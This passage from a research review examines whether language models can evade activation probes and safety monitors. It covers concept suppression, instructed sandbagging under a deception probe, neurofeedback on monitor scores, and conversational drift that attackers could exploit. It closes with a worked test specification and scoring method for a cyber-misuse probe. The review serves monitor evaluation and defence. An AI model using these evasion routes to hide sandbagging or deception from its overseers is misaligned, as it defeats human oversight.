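If the scores had fully returned to the uninstructed level, the probes would have flagged about 1% of sentences. They flagged 5–21%, which suggests that some trace of the concept remained. If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread as the uninstructed scores, these rates would put their average 0.7 to 1.5 standard deviations above the uninstructed mean. The threshold is imprecise, though, because 1% of the uninstructed sentences is only half a sentence. Each model had just 50 of them, since a prompt without an instruction names no concept.

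This trace is compatible with the Suppress results, where most models returned to the uninstructed level or slightly below, because the group chose the layers differently. It measured Suppress at the layer where each model did best, but read each probe at the layer where the concept was easiest to detect, as a developer placing a monitor would.

When Gemma 3 27B was told not to think about a concept, its activations in the later layers still pointed somewhat towards that concept. But the activation vectors were shorter, which brought the score p closer to its uninstructed level. A monitor that divides by the vector's length might therefore detect the concept when a monitor using p would not.

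Models also had much less control in the first half of their layers, and in 19 of the 25 models the ability to raise a concept peaked at 85–100% of the model's depth. The group suggests placing monitors at layers where control is weak. Google's probes for Gemini read a layer halfway up, which is closer to those layers than a probe near the output would be.

### Not thinking about something and hiding it

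Kowalski's group concludes that models can hide a suppressed concept from all four kinds of monitor. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Hiding a concept means representing it without the monitor detecting it, but a model can copy a sentence about a crowded bus perfectly without representing bread at all. If the model did this, a bread monitor was correct not to fire, and the 5–21% would be a false positive rate well above the intended 1% rather than a low detection rate.

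In Pierazzi's terms, the change had to preserve only the copied sentence. The group sensibly discarded trials in which the model copied it wrongly, but the copying did not depend on the concept. The change did not have to preserve a harmful act, or any act that depended on the concept.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) found that probes could still detect concepts that a prompt told models not to mention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probe output at the layer with the largest effect was 0.16 when the prompt left the concept out and 0.79 when it forbade mentioning it. But that layer was the first one reported, and the average seems to include the prompt's own tokens, so the probe may largely have detected the forbidden word in the prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a concept persists while the model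 writes about something else. The prompt also only forbade mentioning the concept, and a model can follow that instruction while thinking about the concept constantly.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used it on Claude models copying a sentence. In two of their three tasks, merely naming a concept in the prompt made it appear in the J-lens almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made it appear about as often as naming it did. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often than that.

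Kowalski's benchmark compares each instruction with a prompt that doesn't name the concept, so it can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of seeing the word. Adding a prompt that names the concept, such as bread, without giving an instruction about it would fix this. The comparison might show that some of the apparent ability to raise a concept on request is a response to the word.

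The two studies also seem to disagree about how much of the concept remains after a "don't think" instruction. This may be partly because they combined tokens differently. Gurnee's group counted a concept as present if it was the J-lens's top word at any layer and token, while Kowalski's main measure averages over the sentence. Averaging would mostly hide a brief spike that Gurnee's measure counts in full, and Kowalski's group found that the remaining signal was strongest on punctuation and on words like "the". The two groups also tested different models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

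Alternatively, the model may represent the concept in a different form. A commenter on the benchmark's post argued that a model told to avoid bread may store something like "avoid bread", which could point in a quite different direction from "bread". The benchmark's creators replied that this was possible but still within the spirit of what they wanted to measure. The distinction matters for monitoring because a developer could train a second probe to detect "avoid bread" if it has its own direction, but would have nothing to detect if the model has stopped representing bread.

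Gurnee and colleagues offer some evidence that deliberately avoiding a concept produces activations a monitor could detect. They gave a model sentences that implied a concept, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name a country the sentence did not describe. When they removed the J-lens direction for France from some of the middle layers, the model wrongly named France about five times as often. The removal hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to, so the model apparently needed to represent France to avoid it. A model copying a sentence about a bus doesn't have to avoid "bread" in this way, because it is unlikely to write the word anyway.

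### Where the behaviour has to survive

A monitor for misuse or cheating usually looks for a property of what the model is doing, not for a word like "bread". Gurnee's group tested whether instructions can change the internal representation of such a property. They showed a model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. But the score from a probe trained to tell real Python from other code, with the J-lens directions removed, stayed at about its usual level, while real Python code raised it by several standard deviations. The results were similar for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters.

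This is encouraging for probes trained on real examples of harmful behaviour, since telling a model to imagine something may not change what those probes read. But an ordinary probe would still include the J-lens directions, so an instruction could change its score more. The instructions also asked the model to imagine a property that wasn't there, while an attacker would want to hide one that was.

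The replication of Lindsey's work comes closest to testing that. The researchers told two Qwen3 models to sandbag (do badly on purpose) on a test of dangerous knowledge while answering general questions normally. A deception probe scored the models' activations over their visible answers. The researchers then added instructions meant to lower the probe's score and checked whether the models kept sandbagging.

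Both models still chose to sandbag on most of the dangerous questions when told to suppress the signal. Qwen3-32B did so on 91% of them, compared with 94% without that instruction, and Qwen3-14B on 96%, compared with 92%. For both models, the probe performed as well as before, within noise, or better at every layer tested. Both had shown strong control over unrelated words in the copying task, which is a good reason not to treat control over a word like "bread" as evidence of control over a deception signal.

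The experiment was small, with 100 questions of each kind, two models and three added instructions. An instruction that mentions deception might also strengthen the deception signal and mask a reduction. Training against the probe or a better prompt could still succeed where these instructions failed.

### What a test with preserved semantics would add

A harmless version of the test could use a concept that the model needs but never writes, as in a set of questions from Gurnee's group. For example, a model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" represents "spider" internally and then answers 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54–70% of the time, depending on the model.

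A tester could tell the model not to think about spiders and then ask the same question. If the spider signal fell to the level found in unrelated text without any instruction, and the model still answered 8, it would have either used the information without the monitor detecting it or reached the answer by another route. Either would be a problem for the monitor. If the answer became wrong as the signal fell, the model would have given up the information instead of hiding it. The copying task can't distinguish these outcomes because the answer is the same whether or not the model represents the concept.

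For harmful behaviour, the test has to record both what the model did and whether the monitor flagged it. Suppose a model is told to cheat on 100 tasks. Without an instruction to keep the probe's score low, it cheats on 95 and the probe flags 90 of those. With the instruction, it cheats on only 30, and the probe flags 18 of those and 2 of the other 70 attempts. The share of cheats the probe misses has risen from about 5% (5 of 95) to 40% (12 of 30). A test that recorded only the flags would put the evasion rate at 80%, because it would also count the 68 unflagged attempts in which the model didn't cheat.

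The instruction therefore makes cheating less common but each cheat much harder to catch, and the number of undetected cheats rises from 5 to 12. Counting only flags would greatly exaggerate the danger, and measuring only the fall in cheating would miss it. The false positive rate also needs checking on honest work done under the same instruction, because the instruction itself may change the score.

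Even a good test of this kind would underestimate some models' control over their activations if it relied on instructions alone. Kowalski and colleagues describe their results as a minimum because they neither trained the models nor searched for better prompts. A model that can set a concept's intensity could in principle stay just below a monitor's threshold, but only if it had information about where the threshold was. An instruction doesn't provide that information, whereas experiments such as those in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) give models feedback on their own activations.

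## Models shown their own monitor scores

The idea of showing a model its own scores comes from neurofeedback, a neuroscience technique in which a person sees a number computed from their brain activity and tries to change it. People can learn to do this without knowing what the number measures. Three research groups have tried the same with language models, and they disagree about what the results mean.

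### Learning from labelled examples

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, used short first-person sentences describing moral and immoral acts. For each sentence, they averaged a model's activations over the tokens and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labeled a sentence 1 if this value was above the median and 0 otherwise. One direction came from a probe that separates moral acts from immoral ones. The others were principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and which often have no obvious meaning.

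The researchers showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences, without saying what the labels meant, and told it to imitate one of the two labels. In one version, the model wrote its own sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied a random sentence and measured the activations as the model processed it.

The activations moved towards the requested label in both versions, generally more in bigger models and later layers. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it sometimes pushed the morality score beyond the range that ordinary sentences produce. The effect was much smaller when the sentence was supplied. Li's group concluded that models can control a limited part of their activations and might use this control to deceive safety monitors.

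One of the group's own results fits that conclusion poorly. Examples labelled by a leading principal component usually moved that component less than examples labelled by other directions did. If the model were sensing the right direction and adjusting it, the matching labels should have worked best. (The comparison favours the other labels a little, because it counts any movement they caused, up or down.)

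### What a reader could work out from the text

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, argue that the model could have succeeded without any access to its own activations. Suppose the sentences with label 1 are about helping strangers and those with label 0 are about cheating. To produce activations that match label 1, the model only has to write another sentence about helping, which anyone who read the examples could do.

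They therefore require privileged access, which in people means knowing one's own mind in a way that others can't. For example, you know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it. For a language model, the group says that access to a quantity is privileged if the model can use the quantity but an observer who sees only the input and output text can't reliably work it out. The observer doesn't have the model's weights, because someone who did could compute every activation.

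The objection also applies to the supplied sentences. After reading the examples, a model may plan to write something moral, and traces of that plan may remain in its activations when the researchers' sentence replaces its own. This matters a great deal for deciding whether models can sense their own states, but less for monitoring, because a leftover plan that lowers a monitor's score is a problem however it arose.

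Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested part of the objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by shuffling the moral and immoral labels on the same sentences before training the probe, so that the probe's direction no longer matched anything in the text. Models that had predicted the original labels well now did little better than always guessing the more common label. For principal components, a simple classifier that read only the input token vectors, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the models' predictions.

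This is good evidence that models can predict the labels from the text alone. But Singh and colleagues did not test whether models could change their activations. An arbitrary direction may also be hard to learn from examples even for a model that has some access to its own states.

### Fifty turns with the same sentence

Aoki's group prevented a model from choosing its words by telling it to repeat one sentence exactly. They also told it to get the highest score it could, and they displayed a score after each of 50 turns. A probe estimated the probability p that the sentence was, for example, positive in sentiment. Some sessions displayed 100p, which rewards positive activations. Others displayed 100 − 100p, which rewards negative ones, and a third set displayed random numbers.

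The group ran this experiment on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using three sets of sentences and five layers per model. At the middle layer, the probe's output on the sentiment sentences rose over the session whichever score the model saw, including the random one. By the last turn, rewarding positive activations had produced significantly higher results than rewarding negative ones in 45 of 120 comparisons, 24 of the probe's output and 21 of the model's own judgement of the sentence. All the effects were small, and the differences in probe output were below half a standard deviation.

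The tests checked only for movement in the rewarded direction. In at least 11 of the 60 comparisons of probe output, the published p-value is above 0.99, meaning the output clearly moved the wrong way. If feedback had no effect, fewer than one such result would be expected. So the feedback changed the activations, but often in the wrong direction, which supports the group's conclusion that these models cannot reliably control them.

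Even some of the 45 successes may have occurred simply because a conversation full of high scores reads as more cheerful. More than half of them came from the sentiment sentences. When the probe leans positive, sessions that reward positive activations display high numbers, while those that reward negative activations display low ones.

Aoki and colleagues caution that failing this test doesn't prove a model lacks control, although passing it would have shown control. The models also did no better when told that the score came from a probe on their activations, with 38 significant comparisons instead of 45.

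### Separating the explanations

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tests which explanation for why a score moves is right. The subject is the model whose activations produce the score, and the writer is the model that writes the sentences. One model can fill both roles, or the writer can be a different model that is shown only the subject's scores. Changing the writer, or fixing the sentence, rules out some of these explanations.

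| Who chooses the sentence | Learning which sentences score well | Choosing sentences by sensing one's own activations | Processing the same sentence differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Another model | Possible | Excluded | Possible |
| The researchers, who fix it | Excluded | Excluded | Possible |

Any writer could easily guess a score with an obvious meaning, such as sentiment, so the group used 42 scores, which they call readouts, and made most of them hard to relate to the text. Six are ordinary probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness. Another 24 measure activations along directions with no clear meaning, half of them from the part of the activations that a separate language model couldn't reconstruct from the words. The last 12 measure how sharply the activations change from token to token. The group rescaled each readout so that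 the middle 98% of a reference set of sentences spans 100 points.

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to feedback, such as the conversation getting longer. Each session with real scores therefore has at least one control session with the same instructions but random scores. The group also ran every test twice, once telling the model to raise the score and once telling it to lower it. The main measure, the objective difference, combines the two:

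objective difference = (real − random, told to raise) − (real − random, told to lower)

In an invented example, a readout starts at 50. When the model is shown random scores, the readout ends at 56 if the model is trying to raise it and at 54 if the model is trying to lower it. When the model is shown its real scores, the readout ends at 59 and 55. The objective difference is (59 − 56) − (55 − 54) = 2 points, which is evidence of control because real scores raised the readout more when the model was trying to raise it. But the readout rose even when the model was trying to lower it, so a positive objective difference doesn't mean that a model can evade a monitor.

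### Free writing and fixed sentences

Five models took turns as writer and subject in sessions of 20 turns. By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts an average of 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models stayed within one point of zero.

Gemma and Qwen moved other models' readouts by similar amounts. To check whether either had an advantage with its own, Baldelli's group predicted each result from the pairs in which writer and subject differed:

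predicted movement = average + writer's skill + subject's susceptibility

No model moved its own readouts significantly more than this formula predicts. The prediction is rough because it rests on only five models, so the test could have missed a small advantage, but privileged access clearly wasn't necessary for most of the movement. The two weakest writers also failed to move Gemma's or Qwen's readouts. If Gemma and Qwen had been changing how they processed the sentences, their readouts should have moved no matter which model wrote them.

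The group then inserted the same fixed sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns. Seven of the ten models had objective differences within 0.2 points of zero. The other three had differences of 1.8 points (Qwen3.5-27B), 1.1 points (Qwen3.6-27B) and 0.4 points (Gemma-4-31B). These effects are real but tiny. A difference of 1.8 between the two instructions means that Qwen3.5-27B moved its readouts by an average of 0.9 points under each instruction, compared with 11 when it could choose its words.

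So both earlier groups were partly right. A few models can slightly alter their activations while processing a fixed text, an effect that Li and colleagues had reported and Aoki and colleagues couldn't reliably find. But when models write freely, learning which sentences score well explains much more of what happens, as Aoki's group had suspected.

### Six safety monitors

Baldelli's group next replaced the readouts with monitors for falsehood, deception, immoral actions, negative sentiment, negative emotion and formal style. They tested eight models on fixed sentences that already scored at least 40 out of 100. In half the sessions, they told the model what the monitor detects and suggested a way to move the score, such as focusing on something unrelated to the deception.

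On average over the monitors, no model lowered the score as instructed. Qwen3.5-27B had an objective difference of about one point, but its score rose relative to the control sessions under both instructions, and rose more when it was trying to raise the score. Three other models had negative objective differences of up to one point, mostly when they knew what the monitor detected. The word "deception" in the instructions alone can't explain this, because the control sessions had the same instructions.

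A second version let the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before each reply, so that it could write down what it had tried. No model kept a positive objective difference for the whole session. The margins of error were much wider, at several points, so this version could easily have missed a one-point effect. In an earlier check, a language model judged the models willing to do the task in about 86% of cases, so unwillingness explains at most a small part of the failure.

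A model can also succeed against one monitor without this showing in its average over all six. Qwen3.5-27B had a lasting positive objective difference on the deception and sentiment monitors without reasoning, and on the falsehood monitor with reasoning. All three results appeared only when the instructions didn't describe the score. Developers usually run one monitor, so these exceptions are worth retesting. But with eight models, six monitors and two kinds of instruction, a few may have appeared by chance.

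The models had 9 to 32 billion parameters, and more capable ones might do better. Baldelli and colleagues note that training that changes a model's weights can teach it to evade activation monitors, so results for frozen models don't cover retrained ones.

### Scores that drift without anyone trying

The monitors' scores on the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. The objective difference cancels this drift, which is right for measuring control. But a monitor may still have stopped working by the last turn, even if the model had no control over its score.

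Suppose a monitor flags anything above 50 and scores a false statement at 65 on the first turn. If scores drift down by 20 points as the conversation continues, the monitor will miss the same statement, even though the model has not controlled its activations. If they drift up by 20, a harmless sentence that scored 35 will trigger a false alarm. A user can produce the activations behind this drift just by continuing the conversation, so an attacker who knew which way a monitor drifts could exploit it without any help from the model.

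Drift is more serious if harmful cases no longer score higher than harmless ones. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked probe scores for states such as wellbeing and impulsivity over ten turns in eight models. The average impulsivity score rose by 0.64 standard deviations. If the scores of harmless conversations are normally distributed, this rise would increase a 1% false positive rate to about 4.6%. But after the first turn, the probes still separated conversations with opposite instructions about these states in nearly every case. A developer could correct this kind of drift by setting a different threshold for later turns.

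Changing a monitor's threshold doesn't help if a conversation reverses which answers score higher. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers, then replayed conversations in which a model claims to be conscious or describes itself as a god. For questions about the topic of the conversation, false answers came to score as more factual than true ones. Answers to unrelated questions, such as basic science, kept roughly their usual order. Most ordinary conversations probably don't have this effect, but an attacker can choose an extreme one like these. Replaying a script that another model had written caused similar changes, so a customer who can supply an invented conversation history might not need to get the monitored model to write any of it.

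Training on longer conversations may reduce the drift but may not eliminate it. When Aoki and colleagues trained their probes on activations from 50 repeated turns with random scores, the probe output on the sentiment sentences still rose.

### Repeating a sentence that the monitor already flags

Keeping the sentence fixed strictly preserves its meaning. If a monitor flags a false statement and the model repeats it word for word, the statement is still false, so a lower score would be a step towards a missed detection.

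This explains why the conclusion differs from the one Kowalski and colleagues drew from the instruction experiments, that models could hide a concept. In those experiments, a model only had to return the score to its usual level for the copied sentence. A flagged sentence's usual score is already high enough to trigger the flag, so the model has to push the score below that level. Few models could do that in either kind of experiment, so the findings are much more consistent than the differing conclusions suggest.

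The researchers inserted a fixed reply, which kept the words the same but meant that the model never decided to deceive anyone. A probe for an intention to deceive may therefore have little to detect, and the result may not carry over to a model that chose to lie. Negative sentiment and formal style aren't misbehaviour, although they are reasonable tests of whether a score can be moved.

Showing a model its score on every turn makes evasion artificially easy, so Baldelli's group describes neurofeedback as a way to estimate an upper bound on the threat. But the setup also fixes the sentence, so the model can't evade the monitor by choosing its words, the method that worked best in the group's own experiments. The result therefore can't be an upper bound for a model that is free to do so.

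### Choosing different words

Whether rewording should count as control depends on the question. Aoki's group is right to exclude it from research into whether models can sense their own states, since an outside writer can do the same. A developer running a monitor has no reason to exclude it, because the developer needs to know whether the score falls while the harm remains. A model in use normally chooses its own words, so Li and colleagues expect real evasion to resemble free writing more than a fixed sentence.

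The success of outside writers broadens the threat, because someone with access only to a monitor's scores could use one model to find wording that lowers the scores on another. Most deployed monitors don't display their scores, so that access limits this attack more than any special ability of the monitored model does.

But the 24-point result is not evidence of evasion, because the writers could produce any sentence of 10 to 20 words on any subject and did not have to preserve a meaning. Li's group also points out that a model has fewer words to choose from if another system checks its output.

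None of the three groups tested the case in between, where the model can choose its words but must still do the harm. One of Baldelli's deception scenarios would suit this test. The model plays a pet-shop salesperson with a quota to meet, and a customer asks whether a breed has health problems, which it does. In the existing test, the model must repeat a specific lie. A tester could instead let it answer in any words, show it the monitor's score, and count a success only if the answer scores below the threshold and would still mislead the customer. An outside writer could attempt the same task for comparison. If the outside writer did as well as the model, developers could search for evasive wording without relying on the monitored model's cooperation.

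## The cases compared, and a test specification worked through

The eight tests described so far limited the attacker in different ways. A dash in the table means the published result doesn't depend on any limit or check of that kind.

| Case | Who makes the change | Available transformations | Preserved semantics | Plausibility | Preprocessing | Knowledge of the monitor | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
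| Android malware | Malware author | Adding code from benign apps | App still installs and starts | Added code comes from real apps | Must survive removal of unused code | Complete | Share of altered apps that evade |
| PDF malware | Malware author | Deleting, inserting and swapping objects | Sandbox still records malicious behaviour | File still opens | – | Detector's scores | Share of files still caught |
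| Activation steering | Researcher with the weights | Adding a vector to the activations | Reply has no stock refusal phrase | – | – | No monitor to evade | Share of harmful requests answered |
| Gemini's probes | Language model rewriting a request | Any text prompt | Answer as harmful as an unguarded model's | Natural story requested, not measured | – | None in the final test | Miss rate |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Paid participants | Messages to the model | Answer at least half as good as an unguarded model's | – | – | Refusals | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries |
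| Activation watermarking | Automated prompt search | Text prompts | Reply is harmful | – | – | Everything except the key | Share of harmful replies missed |
| Models told what to think about | The model | Its internal state while it copies a sentence | Sentence stays the same | Visible text can't change | – | Name of the concept | Shift in the score, share flagged |
| Models shown their scores | The model | Its internal state over a fixed sentence | Sentence stays the same | Visible text can't change | – | Its score after every turn | Shift in the score compared with random feedback |

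Researchers leave the preprocessing column empty more often than any other. Malware research has a similar gap. For three of the eleven attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues compared, the researchers didn't consider preprocessing, and for four others they discussed a step or condition that would defeat the attack. Leaving preprocessing out makes the attacker too strong only if the service cleans the text and gives the model the cleaned version.

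Plausibility is the next most neglected constraint. Leaving it out is correct if only the probe monitors the conversation, because requiring it would make the attacker too weak. But if a person or a second model also reads the conversation, leaving it out makes the attacker too strong, unless the test includes that reader, as Anthropic's bounty did with its text classifier.

Every case has an entry in the semantics column, but some of the checks are too loose and others too strict. Checking a steered reply for refusal phrases makes the attacker too strong, because a reply without them may still be useless. A model that must repeat a fixed sentence can't reword anything, which makes it weaker than a model in normal use. The lack of feedback in the final Gemini test also makes the attacker too weak.

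These results can't be used to rank the monitors because their measures of success differ too much. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say in the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that results in the field are routinely incomparable because papers use different assumptions and methods.

### How much a meaning check can change a result

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured how much an attack's success depends on its constraints. They studied two attacks that swap words for synonyms until a classifier mislabels a text, such as a film review. Both were supposed to preserve meaning, but one turned "surprisingly romantic ride" into "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

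The group asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". The two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. The wording of the question matters, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

The group then put stricter constraints on one of the attacks, TextFooler. They required swapped words and whole sentences to be much more similar to the originals, using thresholds matched to human ratings, and added a grammar checker. On five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate by less than 2 points, while removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 53–87%, so the meaning checks caused nearly all of the drop. The drop may be larger than it should be, since a strict automatic threshold also rejects good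 synonyms.

Loose constraints can also make a weak search method look strong. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than an older attack, but under looser constraints. When Morris's group ran both search methods under TextFooler's constraints, the older one succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. Under stricter constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The older method also needed over 40 times as many queries. A comparison of two probes should likewise give the attacker the same limits and budget against both.

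Morris and colleagues sort constraints on text into four kinds: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original characters, and non-suspicion, which means the text doesn't look altered. A misuse test for a private chat can drop most of these, because the user doesn't care about grammar or overlap, and the usefulness of the answer matters more than the meaning of the request. Non-suspicion doesn't apply in one of the group's examples, where people who download an illegally copied PDF may know that someone has altered it and not mind.

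Where a human reviewer reads flagged conversations, the group's test for non-suspicion is worth copying. Judges see a mix of real and altered texts and say which are which. If they are right only half the time, they can't tell the two apart. They were right 69.2% of the time for the original TextFooler and 58.8% for the stricter version.

### Describing who the attacker is

Vassilev and colleagues list four things an attacker of a generative model might control: some of the training data, the queries, outside resources such as web pages that the model reads, and the model's parameters. The degree of query access varies, as some services let users change how randomly the model picks its words or show them the probability of each word. The taxonomy uses the term "misuse enablement" for the goal of getting forbidden help.

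These categories need two additions for activation monitors. One is an attacker who edits activations, who has more control than a user who sends queries but doesn't necessarily change any parameters. The other is a model that evades its own monitor, because all four kinds of control belong to someone acting on the model.

The taxonomy also treats adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. But an ordinary user who learns from refusals also adapts, while knowing almost nothing about the system. A test specification should therefore list the feedback an attacker gets separately from what the attacker knows.

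### A specification for a cyber-misuse probe

Suppose a company runs a chat service and uses a probe to block help with cyberattacks. Users can send text and images and edit their earlier messages. They can't change the company's instructions to the model or write any part of its reply. The probe reads the request and the reply. If it flags a conversation, the service stops the reply and shows a refusal. The service blocks an account after ten flags.

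Before the test, the company sets the threshold so that the probe flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations. This takes a lot of data, because in 10,000 harmless conversations the company would expect only about ten flags, give or take six. With 100,000 it would expect 100, give or take 20.

The specification has a separate entry for each of three attackers. Its numbers are illustrative, and a company should set its own based on how persistent its attackers are.

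| | Ordinary user | Holder of the weights | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Any text or images, over any number of turns | The same on the service, anything on a private copy | Anything the model writes, but no edits to its activations, weights or logs |
| Harm check | Answer at least half as useful as an unguarded model's, by an expert rubric | The same | Model completes a forbidden task on a simulated network |
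| Feedback | Refusals and account blocks | The same from the service, all scores and gradients from the private copy | Three versions: none, a description of the monitor, or its score after every turn |
| Budget | 300 conversations per tester, on at most five accounts | The same on the service, unlimited but reported on the private copy | 30 turns per task, with no training |

In the entry for the ordinary user, testers start with a goal, such as getting a particular kind of forbidden help, and can reword the request as much as they like. Every message goes through the service's normal preprocessing, so the test needs no separate rule for it. There is no plausibility rule because only the probe checks the conversations. If the company adds a second check, an attack should count only if it gets past both.

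Testers also need harmless security questions reworded in the same ways as the harmful ones. Otherwise a probe could do well by flagging every unusual request about security.

The second entry is for a service built on an open model, or for a company worried that someone has stolen its weights. Attackers with the weights can run the model without the probe, so they would attack the service only if it offered something extra, such as tools or more computing power. They may use their own copy to plan an attack, but the attack counts as a success only if it works through the service's ordinary interface.

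Testers can also edit activations on the private copy and let the model continue from the edited state. The company should report those results separately from successes through the interface. If edits succeed and prompts fail, the probe's success may depend on the limits of what prompts can do, and the company should search harder for prompts that evade the probe before trusting it.

The third entry is for a model that pursues a forbidden task on its own. A user who tells the model to hide its actions belongs in the first entry, because the instruction is just more text. The simulated network makes the harm check fairly objective, since testers can see whether the model completed the task and don't have to judge its prose. They should record task completion separately from the monitor's flags.

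This entry also needs control sessions, some in which the model does permitted work under the same instructions and others in which it sees random scores. A model rewarded during training for a low probe score needs a separate test, because training changes its weights.

### Scoring 1,000 rewritten requests

Suppose that testers rewrite 1,000 harmful requests, one attempt each, with these results:

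| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| No harmful answer | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

To fill in the "flagged" column, the testers must record the probe's decision without acting on it, because a blocked request has no complete answer to judge. They can do this on a copy of the service after the attacks end, so the attackers still see the usual refusals.

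There are three rates that a company might report:

- Raw evasion is 400/1,000, or 40%. It counts every unflagged request, even if the attacker got nothing useful.
- The harmful and unflagged rate is 150/1,000, or 15%. It measures how often a rewrite gets the attacker what they want.
- The miss rate among requests that stay harmful is 150/600, or 25%. It measures how often the probe fails when there is something to catch.

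The 40% is a poor measure of danger, since 250 of the 400 unflagged requests gave the attacker no harmful help. Of the other two rates, one can change without the other. Suppose a clumsier rewriter spoils more requests, so that only 200 still get harmful answers and 50 of those go unflagged. The harmful and unflagged rate drops to 5% because the attacker has become worse, but the probe is no better and its miss rate is still 25%.

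A company should therefore report both, along with the probe's miss rate on the original requests at the same threshold. With 600 harmful answers, the 25% has a margin of sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, assuming the requests are independent.

### What a judge's mistakes do to the score

Nobody can read every answer in a large test, so a language model usually judges which ones are harmful. Two error rates determine how far its count is off. Let q₁ be the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises as harmful, and q₀ the share of harmless answers that it recognises as harmless. If θ is the true share of harmful answers, the judge reports

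p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge labels every harmful answer correctly but mislabels 5% of harmless ones as harmful. It then adds 20 of the 400 harmless answers to the harmful total, which becomes 620. If its mistakes are equally common among flagged and unflagged requests, on average 12.5 of the 20 will come from unflagged requests.

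| Rate | True value | With the judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evasion | 40% | 40% |
| Harmful and unflagged | 15% | 16.25% |
| Miss rate among harmful answers | 25% | 26.2% |

Raw evasion doesn't change because it doesn't depend on the judge. The correction recovers the true total, since (0.62 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.6.

These shifts are small only because the probe misses so many harmful answers. Suppose a better probe misses 6 of the 600 harmful answers and still leaves 250 harmless ones unflagged. Its true miss rate is 1%, but the judge would count 18.5 misses out of 620, or 3.0%. The measured miss rate depends more on the judge's mistakes as the probe improves.

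If the judge instead overlooks 20% of the harmful answers and makes no other mistakes, the harmful and unflagged rate falls from 15% to 12%. The miss rate stays at 25%, because its numerator and denominator both fall by 20%.

All of this assumes that the judge is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged requests, which may be false. A disguise that confuses the probe may also confuse the judge. The checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) requires a justification for using one set of judge error rates for several models. The same caution applies here, so testers should estimate the judge's error rates separately for the two groups.

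### How reliable judges are

A 5% error rate would be good for a judge under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models, under direct requests and four kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Attacks and unfamiliar models both changed the style of the answers, and judges that had agreed well with people on standard test sets did much worse on these answers.

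For that figure, the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already called harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Accuracy over all answers would presumably be higher. But the answers they kept determine an attack's success rate, so the result is still a problem for any test that relies on a single judge.

The human labels also measured whether the model complied, not whether its answer would work, so code that didn't run could still count as harmful. That standard is too loose for the specification above. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with those labels would overstate how much useful help attackers got.

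Other comparisons found substantial disagreement between judges too. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the attack success rates from two recent judges differed by about 30% on each of two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that different judges' verdicts on individual answers were only moderately correlated. Using several judges would reveal such disagreements, but the judges can still all make the same mistake.

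Repeated attempts make false positives much worse. If a judge wrongly calls 5% of harmless answers harmful and an attacker gets 20 harmless answers to the same request, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With 300 attempts it is practically certain. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 small variations of a request and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful.

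For the hypothetical probe, people with security expertise should therefore check every unflagged answer that the judge labels harmful, which is a manageable number (about 162 in the example). They should also check a random sample of the unflagged answers that the judge labels harmless, to estimate how many successes it misses. If an answer is code, running it on an isolated network is a better check than a judge or a reader.

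### What 300 failures prove

Now suppose that a tester makes 300 attempts against the probe and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

So the tester can be fairly confident that the success rate is below about 1%. That may still be too high, because an attacker with a 1% success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts.

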